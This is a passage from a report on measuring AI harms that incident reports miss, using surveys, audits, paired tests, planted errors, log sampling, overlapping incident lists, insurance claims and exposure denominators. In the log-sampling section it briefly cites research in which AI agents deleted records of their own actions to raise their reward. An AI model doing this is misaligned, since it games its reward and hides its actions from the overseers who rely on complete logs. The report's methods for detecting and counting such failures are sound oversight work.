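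McGregor recommends that companies have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. This could make products safer, but the public would still have no count of the harms.

Companies find it harder to justify withholding safety information when the rules clearly define what they must report. When American rules were unclear about which safety documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or gave confusing answers. One manufacturer later recalled cars for the same problems the regulator had identified.

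### The case against mandates

Opponents of mandatory reporting argue that it costs money, distracts engineers during an emergency and overwhelms officials with trivial reports. Companies may also report everything so that nobody can accuse them of hiding something. American financial institutions, for example, file several million suspicious-activity reports a year, probably more than investigators can study closely.

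Arnold and Llerena propose ways to limit the burden. A company could send a short notice during an incident and the details afterwards, or combine less urgent cases in a periodic report. Companies could file brief reports on a broad range of events and full reports on only the worst. The state laws cover so few developers that a flood of reports seems unlikely. At the August hearing, the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

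A large number of incident reports is manageable if someone is assigned to read them. The aviation reporting system has averaged roughly 40,000 a year. Its experience suggests that a government should pay for analysts before it widens the definition of a reportable incident, or the extra reports will be of little use.

A more serious worry is that developers may skip risk assessments, or do them badly, if the findings can trigger a report. Arnold and Llerena, who raise this concern, suggest minimum standards for the assessments.

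McGregor describes a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, that would define the main terms and create a voluntary path to federal incident reporting. McGregor also recommends that governments begin with security incidents, since companies and officials are already used to sharing information about them. A law that starts there would probably be the easiest to pass, but it would leave discrimination and self-harm until later, even though they already reach the public record less often than security breaches.

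## Measuring harms without waiting for reports

Reporting laws and news catalogues depend on someone coming forward. Researchers can study harms without waiting for reports by questioning people who never complained, rechecking decisions that nobody disputed, or planting a known fault to see whether anyone catches it.

### Victim surveys with questions about AI

Surveys can include victims who told nobody. Gallup asked a random sample of 5,173 American adults about scams they had experienced in 2025, reported or not. Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026) estimates that 6% of adults, about 15 million people, were victims and lost $68 billion. That is 3.3 times the $20.9 billion that victims reported to the FBI, and less than half of the Consumer Federation of America's $148 billion estimate. At 6%, only about 310 respondents would have been victims, so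 a few large answers could have changed the total considerably.

Adding questions about AI to such a survey would cost little, but the wording would matter. Carr and colleagues found that far more Canadians recalled a cybercrime after reading specific examples. So "Did someone phone you in a voice you knew, and turn out to be a stranger?" should work better than "Were you a victim of AI fraud?" But examples can only help people recall what they noticed at the time.

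A survey of 1,500 adults in the United States and four European countries by the security company Malwarebytes shows the difficulty of measuring AI harms by asking people about them. Help Net Security's *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated* (2026) reports that half of the respondents said they had encountered an AI-driven scam in the past year, while 85% said they could no longer tell what was real from what AI had generated, so at least 35% said both. Some of these people may have learned afterwards that AI was involved, but others were probably guessing.

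Another survey, by the caller-identification company Truecaller, has a similar weakness. According to Digital IT News' *Truecaller Report*, one in four respondents had lost money to a scam within a year, about four times Gallup's rate. Of those who lost money, 53% said they had received a deepfake voice call, compared with 22% of those scammers had targeted unsuccessfully. Cloned voices may be more persuasive, but people who lost money to a caller also have a reason to decide that the voice was fake.

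Wrong guesses can hide a trend completely. Let $\pi$ be the true share of scam victims who heard a cloned voice, $s$ the share of those victims who recognise it, and $f$ the share of other victims who wrongly suspect it. Then

$$\text{share who say yes} = \pi s + (1-\pi)f$$

Suppose 10% of victims heard a cloned voice and half of them recognised it, while 20% of the victims who had not heard one wrongly suspected they had. The survey would find that 23% of victims reported a cloned voice. If the true share doubled to 20%, the survey would find 26%, and most readers would conclude that little had changed.

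The formula can also be solved for $\pi$, which equals the share who say yes minus $f$, all divided by $s - f$. To estimate $s$ and $f$, the survey team could ask a random subset of victims for the messages or images they received and have specialists examine them. This would work better for fake images than for fake voices, because few victims have recordings of their phone calls.

### Random audits

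Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits to about 24.3 million people, estimates fraud by having a specialist team check a sample of claims rather than relying on tip-offs. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that 3.2% of benefit spending, or £9.9 billion out of £308.6 billion, was overpaid in the year to March 2026. Fraud accounted for 2.2% of spending, claimants' mistakes for 0.6% and officials' mistakes for 0.4%. Because the team knows how much it checked, DWP can estimate a rate as well as a total.

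An audit finds only the errors its checks can reveal. Until 2022, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions reviewed state pensions using its own files and did not contact the pensioners. When it began full reviews, it found new types of error, and it warns against comparing figures from before and after the change.

The measured loss depends just as much on what counts as an overpayment. The headline overpayment rate for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, is 2.3%, or £660 million. This excludes another 3.6% that went to people whose needs had changed but whom the Department for Work and Pensions would not reasonably expect to know that they should report it. Including those payments would raise the total to about £1.7 billion.

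Even a large audit has gaps. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026) notes that sampling covered 91% of the year's spending. DWP reuses old rates for benefits it didn't measure that year, and usually borrows a similar benefit's rate for those it has never measured. Its estimates for about £28 billion of spending therefore rest on assumptions. Small changes are also hard to detect. The overpayment rate for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, fell from 9.5% to 8.5%, a difference worth almost £800 million a year, but DWP could not rule out chance.

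A company could audit its AI agents in the same way, by picking 1,000 finished tasks at random and having specialists redo them without seeing the agent's answers. If 32 turned out to be wrong, the error rate would be 3.2%, with a margin of error from about 2.3% to 4.5%. This method suits errors that go unnoticed, because the specialists check work that nobody has questioned. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, warns that a failing agent may still appear to work normally while it produces plausible but wrong results.

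Audits are a poor way to find failures that happen once in 100,000 tasks, since a sample of 1,000 would almost always miss them. Audits also need a right answer to check against. A specialist can redo a tax calculation but can't say for certain whether one rejected applicant deserved the job.

### Planted tests

When there is no right answer to check a decision against, a tester can submit two cases that should get the same result. The woman rejected by iTutorGroup's software did this with two applications that differed only in her birth date. To find a subtler bias, a tester can send many matched pairs and look at those in which only one application succeeds.

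Suppose a tester sends an AI tool 1,000 pairs of applications, and the two in each pair differ only in whether the applicant's name suggests a man or a woman. Both applicants advance in 130 pairs, neither does in 770, only the man does in 70, and only the woman does in 30. Overall, 20% of the men advance and 16% of the women do. If the tool were unbiased, each of the 100 split pairs would be equally likely to favor the man or the woman, so about 50 would go each way. A split at least as uneven as 70 to 30 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

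Matched pairs also make a small bias easier to detect. Finding a gap between success rates of 20% and 15% takes about 900 ordinary applicants from each group. If the tool favours one group in 6% of pairs and the other in 1%, about 220 pairs are enough, because matching removes most of the differences unrelated to the trait being tested.

Paired applications that differ in only one trait isolate the effect of that trait, but they can miss bias that comes from differences between careers. A hiring tool might mark people down for gaps in employment, which could affect more women than men. Paired applications with identical careers would not show this bias, while a comparison of real applicants would. Fake applications also deceive employers and waste their time, which an auditor with access to the software could avoid by rescoring real applications with one trait changed.

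Planted errors measure how well people check an AI system's work. Suppose a manager hides 50 known errors in a batch of AI-written code, and reviewers catch 20 of them and also find 12 real ones. They caught 40% of the planted errors. If they catch real errors equally well, the 12 are 40% of the total:

$$\text{real errors} = \frac{12 \times 50}{20} = 30$$

About 18 real errors would then remain. Chance alone makes this estimate imprecise, since catching 20 out of 50 is consistent with a true detection rate from about 28% to 54%, which would put the total number of real errors between 22 and 43.

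Planting errors that are too easy to spot would be a worse mistake. If reviewers catch real errors only half as often as planted ones, the batch contains 60 real errors, not 30. Using real errors from earlier work would help, although reviewers may remember them. The manager also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any the reviewers missed.

The same calculation works for automated monitors. A security team could insert 50 records of forbidden actions into an agent's logs and count how many the monitor flags. Trout and colleagues describe a related practice, *chaos testing*, in which engineers deliberately introduce faults into a complex system. In a group of AI agents, they might make one agent pass on fabricated data and see whether the others catch it or spread it. This measures how well the system contains a fault, but not how often such faults would occur without the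 test.

### Sampling usage logs

AI developers that run their own models have records of real use, so they can look for harm directly. By the rule of three, if a harm appears in none of $n$ randomly chosen conversations, its rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. If 3,000 conversations show no harm, the rate is below about 0.1%. That is reassuring for a small service, but a service with a billion conversations a week could still have up to about a million harmful ones.

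The limit also assumes that readers recognise every harm. If they would spot only half of the harmful conversations, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

For rare harms, developers usually search with automated classifiers instead of reading conversations at random. They then also need to sample the conversations the classifier doesn't flag. Suppose it flags 100,000 of 10 million conversations. Reviewers read 500 of those and find 100 harmful, so about 20,000 of the flagged conversations are harmful. They also read 2,000 of the 9.9 million unflagged conversations and find one harmful. That rate implies about 5,000 more, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 28,000. Reviewers who read only flagged conversations would not know whether the 20,000 were nearly all of the harmful conversations or less than half.

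Sampling conversation logs works well for finding harms that occur within one conversation, such as a bad answer to someone in crisis. Emotional dependence is harder to find because each conversation may look harmless. Reviewers would have to follow the same users over time, which is much more intrusive.

Privacy is the main obstacle to measuring harms by reading a random sample of conversations. Someone who reads 3,000 of them will mostly read private matters unrelated to the harm, and deleting names may not hide a person whose story is distinctive. Software can do most of the reading and return only totals, but people still have to read some conversations to learn how often the software is wrong.

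Having the developer's staff inspect conversations exposes the fewest to new readers, because staff already have access, but the company has an interest in finding few harms. Outside researchers are more credible but need the developer's permission, as METR did when it investigated OpenAI's agents for six days.

As a compromise, an outside auditor could define the harm, draw a random sample of conversations, read them on the developer's own computers and take away only the totals. The auditor should control the sample because a developer that chooses which conversations to show can skew the result. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act and its code of practice require some AI systems to be monitored after release without specifying how to analyse the data. Regulators could therefore ask for random samples without creating a new duty.

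Some uses, such as running an open-weight model on a private computer, leave no log that a developer can sample. Other uses leave incomplete logs. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites research in which AI agents deleted records of their own actions when doing so raised their reward, sometimes without instructions to delete them. Security techniques can show that nobody has altered a log, but not that the log includes every action.

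### Overlapping lists

Two incomplete lists can reveal how much both of them miss. Suppose one list has 400 incidents, another has 300, and 60 appear on both. The second list caught 60 of the first list's 400 incidents, or 15%. If it catches 15% of all incidents, its 300 entries are 15% of the total, so there are 2,000. In general, with lists of $n_1$ and $n_2$ incidents and $m$ on both,

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

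The two lists contain 640 different incidents (400 + 300 − 60) out of an estimated 2,000 (400 × 300 ÷ 60), so about 1,360 are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations, by marking some fish, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

The formula assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. News-based lists break this assumption. Suppose 2,000 incidents happen but journalists cover only 500 of them. If one list includes 400 of the 500 and the other includes 300, they will share about 240. The formula then gives 500, which is the number of incidents in the news and leaves out the other 1,500.

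Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on substantially overlapping sources, so they probably have this problem. Both also over-represent well-known companies. *Whose Risks Count?* found more incidents linked to OpenAI than to any company in its sample of US-listed firms except Alphabet, Google's owner. Incidents likely to get onto both lists increase the overlap and lower the estimate.

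Messy entries can inflate the estimate. The OECD's software groups news articles from a four-day window, so a later article about the same event can become a second incident. If researchers fail to recognise an incident that is on both lists, $m$ is too small and $N$ too large. Some entries aren't single incidents. OECD's *AI Deepfake Voice Scams Target 1 in 4 Americans* (2026) is one entry in the monitor but describes calls to a quarter of the population. Because there are errors in both directions, the estimate for all AI incidents could be too high or too low, and researchers couldn't tell which from the calculation.

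Theodoro tested how well the method counts the actions of AI agents. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and compared three records: the agents' own activity reports, the servers' access logs and the final state of the system. For 15 to 45 seconds in each run of the main test, Theodoro cut off the programs that forwarded the first two records, so both lost data at the same time. A separate ledger held the true number of actions.

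The 95% margin around the estimate contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded 23 runs because of faults in the data, and counting them as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. With only the first two records, the margin contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, presumably because both were missing many of the same actions. The final state worked as a check because it didn't depend on the programs that failed.

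Earlier tests with simulated losses show how the method can go wrong unnoticed. Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The margin of error then contained the true value only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. Matching records by what an action did, instead of by an exact identifier, cut the success rate to 40% in one of two settings, because two similar but separate actions looked like one action on both lists.

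Researchers counting AI harms would do better with largely independent sources. For sexual deepfakes, they could compare a helpline's cases with police records, if both used the same definition and had a safe way to match victims. The number of victims matters as well as the number of incidents. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate both unrecorded incidents and the deaths in them. Multiplying the number of unrecorded incidents by the average recorded death toll would be simpler, but it would overcount deaths if unrecorded incidents tend to be smaller.

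Whatever the sources, the formula can't count harms that have no chance of getting onto either list, such as the rejection of an applicant who suspects nothing and so never calls a lawyer or a journalist.

### Insurance claims

Insurers keep a record that public databases lack, which is what each incident cost. They also need to predict losses, since they lose money if they charge too little. Trout and colleagues propose this formula for insuring an AI agent:

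$$\text{premium} = \frac{\text{severity} \times \text{probability} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{system} \times \text{sector} \times \text{accumulation}}{1 - \text{profit margin}}$$

Severity is the cost of an incident, and the next two terms are the chance of an incident per use and the number of uses. The system and sector terms adjust for the agent's safeguards and the industry it works in. The accumulation term covers the chance that one fault hits many customers at once, a serious concern when three companies supply over 80% of the market for the underlying models.

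Suppose an agent handles 100,000 tasks a year, one in 10,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim is £5,000. The insurer expects 10 claims costing £50,000. If the system and sector terms are 1, the accumulation term is 1.2 and the profit margin is 20%, the premium is £75,000.

Few AI claims exist yet, and old ones go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest filling the gaps with other evidence:

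- For severity, insurers can use the cost of similar incidents without AI, such as a data leak by an employee. Testers who try to break the system can show how bad the worst case might be.
- For probability, they can run the agent on realistic tasks and count its failures.
- For exposure, they can get usage data from the company that supplies the model, much as some car insurers track driving.

The tests measure the particular system a customer uses, while average insurance claims would mix good and bad systems. But a test gives a failure rate only for the tasks the tester chose. If customers use the system for other tasks, the premium will be wrong until claims arrive.

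The report's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and several co-authors work for insurers and brokers, so their employers stand to gain from the wider use of AI insurance that the report argues for. Insurance has helped to measure and reduce harm before, though. In the United States, malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled confidential claims to learn what was going wrong. Patient deaths fell from about one in 10,000 in the 1970s to a tenth of that rate by the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues cite the project, along with other insurers' efforts, as a major reason.

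AI claims are harder to find. As of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from "silent" cover, meaning older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. When an agent's mistake leads to a claim under such a policy, the insurer may record the loss as professional negligence or a cyber incident, without labeling it as AI-related.

Exclusions also keep losses out of insurance claims data. Since January 2026, standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, an American industry body, has let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A business with that exclusion isn't covered for these losses, so they stay in its own accounts. If AI claims fall after 2026, one reason may be that insurers have stopped covering the losses. Insurers could keep some of the evidence by recording rejected claims, but a business that knows it isn't covered may not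 file one.

Insurance claims data leave out much of the loss even when the victim is insured. Trout and colleagues cite a finding that cyber policies cover only 28% of the cost of the average breach at insured businesses. Many cases settle privately, and there is evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information. Insurers also have no interest in harms that nobody can sue over, so a chatbot's influence on its users' opinions would never appear in their records.

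### The exposure problem

All these methods can show how much harm there is, but finding out whether AI is becoming more dangerous also requires a denominator, the amount of exposure, which is usually unknown. Santoro (2026) calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*. He advises the project behind Mengesha and colleagues' framework.

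Santoro contrasts self-driving cars, where miles driven are an obvious denominator for calculating harm rates, with hiring software. He cites a Harvard Business School report estimating that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. But nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes, because employers don't have to say when they use it and vendors don't report volumes.

In medicine, it is hard to choose the denominator for an injury rate. Suppose a hospital links 10 injuries to AI in a year. In that year its AI systems produced a million outputs, doctors made 50,000 decisions with AI advice, and 5,000 patient visits involved AI. The injury rate is 1 in 100,000 outputs, 1 in 5,000 decisions or 1 in 500 visits, and all three are correct. If the hospital added an AI system that ran in the background, the extra outputs would lower the rate per output and make the hospital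 look safer, even if no patient were better off.

Mengesha and colleagues' framework requires analysts to choose a denominator before collecting data. Every question takes the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the event to count and T the period. For self-driving cars, the question is roughly "Among automated vehicles on US public roads, how many incidents involving injury or property damage occur per million miles in a calendar year?"

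The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best available of four tiers of evidence:

1. Read the figure from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. Combine partial sources into an estimate.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Decline to answer.

The last tier applies when the experts can't agree or when their range spans more than two orders of magnitude, for example from 100 to more than 10,000. Overall confidence is only as high as confidence in the weaker estimate, so an excellent count of harm can't make up for a poor guess at exposure.

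Comparing the periods gives one of four trajectories:

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Escalating: act urgently |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding: continue the current strategy | Concentrating: protect the people still at risk |

Federal records contained 537 self-driving car incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 incidents per million miles to 5.4. The trajectory is "mitigating" because harm grew more slowly than exposure.

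Even this denominator was partly guesswork. Santoro describes mileage as accessible, but Mengesha and colleagues had no mileage figure for either calendar year. They interpolated estimates from an industry association, then extended them using two mileage announcements by Waymo, the largest operator, and a guess at its market share. They then ran a simulation that allowed each mileage estimate to be wrong by a factor of 1.5, and found a 91% chance that "mitigating" was right.

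The name suggests that safeguards are working, but the calculation can't show that, because the rate would also fall if companies added most of their new miles on easier roads. A falling rate also doesn't show that the cars are safer than human drivers, which would require a comparison with the crashes they prevented.

Trout and colleagues tried to measure the trend in harm from advanced AI as a whole by building two indexes. The incident index combines news incidents, lawsuits and developers' own reports of abuse, and the usage index combines users, messages, computing volume and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and usage by roughly 350%, so incidents per use fell by about 80% over the period. The decline also appeared in 44 of 45 checks that left out one or two data sources.

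The direction of the trend is therefore fairly robust, but its meaning is less clear. The index has only three yearly points, and it combines actual harms with accounts that developers banned before any harm occurred. News coverage may also have failed to keep up with use. If reporters lost interest in routine AI failures, incidents per use would fall even if the technology stayed as unreliable as before. An average across all uses can also hide a growing danger in one of them, so there is reason to ask narrower questions.

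Narrower questions often cannot be answered. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether wrongful arrests due to facial recognition were becoming more common in the United States. Civil liberties lawyers had documented 10 cases by the end of 2024. Seven federal agencies had made about 60,000 searches over several years, but nobody has a complete count for state and local police, who do most of the searching. The range of possible answers was so wide that the researchers declined to classify the trend.

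Declining to give an estimate is useful if someone acts to fill the gap in the data. Here, requiring police forces to publish their number of searches would supply the missing denominator. A count of zero in a database would instead suggest that no action was needed.

A question takes one or two hours to evaluate, according to Mengesha and colleagues, so the calculation is cheap. Collecting better data costs far more. The costs in the table are rough comparisons because they depend on sample size and how easily researchers can get access.

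| Method | Step it repairs | Likely cost | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim survey | Reporting, and recognition if the questions describe events | High: thousands of interviews, though adding AI questions to an existing survey is cheap | Statistics offices, polling companies |
| Random audit | Noticing and recognition | High: specialists redo each case | Regulators, companies that use AI |
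| Paired applications | Noticing | Low to moderate: hundreds of matched pairs | Regulators, academics, software vendors |
| Planted errors | Noticing | Low: reviewers' time and a secret list | Companies that use AI, AI developers |
| Log sampling | Noticing and reporting, with AI's role already known | Moderate: readers and privacy controls | AI developers, outside auditors with access |
| Overlapping lists | Reporting and recording | Low if two independent lists exist, high if not | Researchers, police forces and helplines together |
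| Insurance claims | Reaching a defender, because the insurer pays | Low once insurers label AI claims | Insurers, insurance regulators |
| Exposure estimate | None of the steps, but it turns a count into a rate | Low for the calculation, high for missing usage data | Researchers, governments, AI developers |
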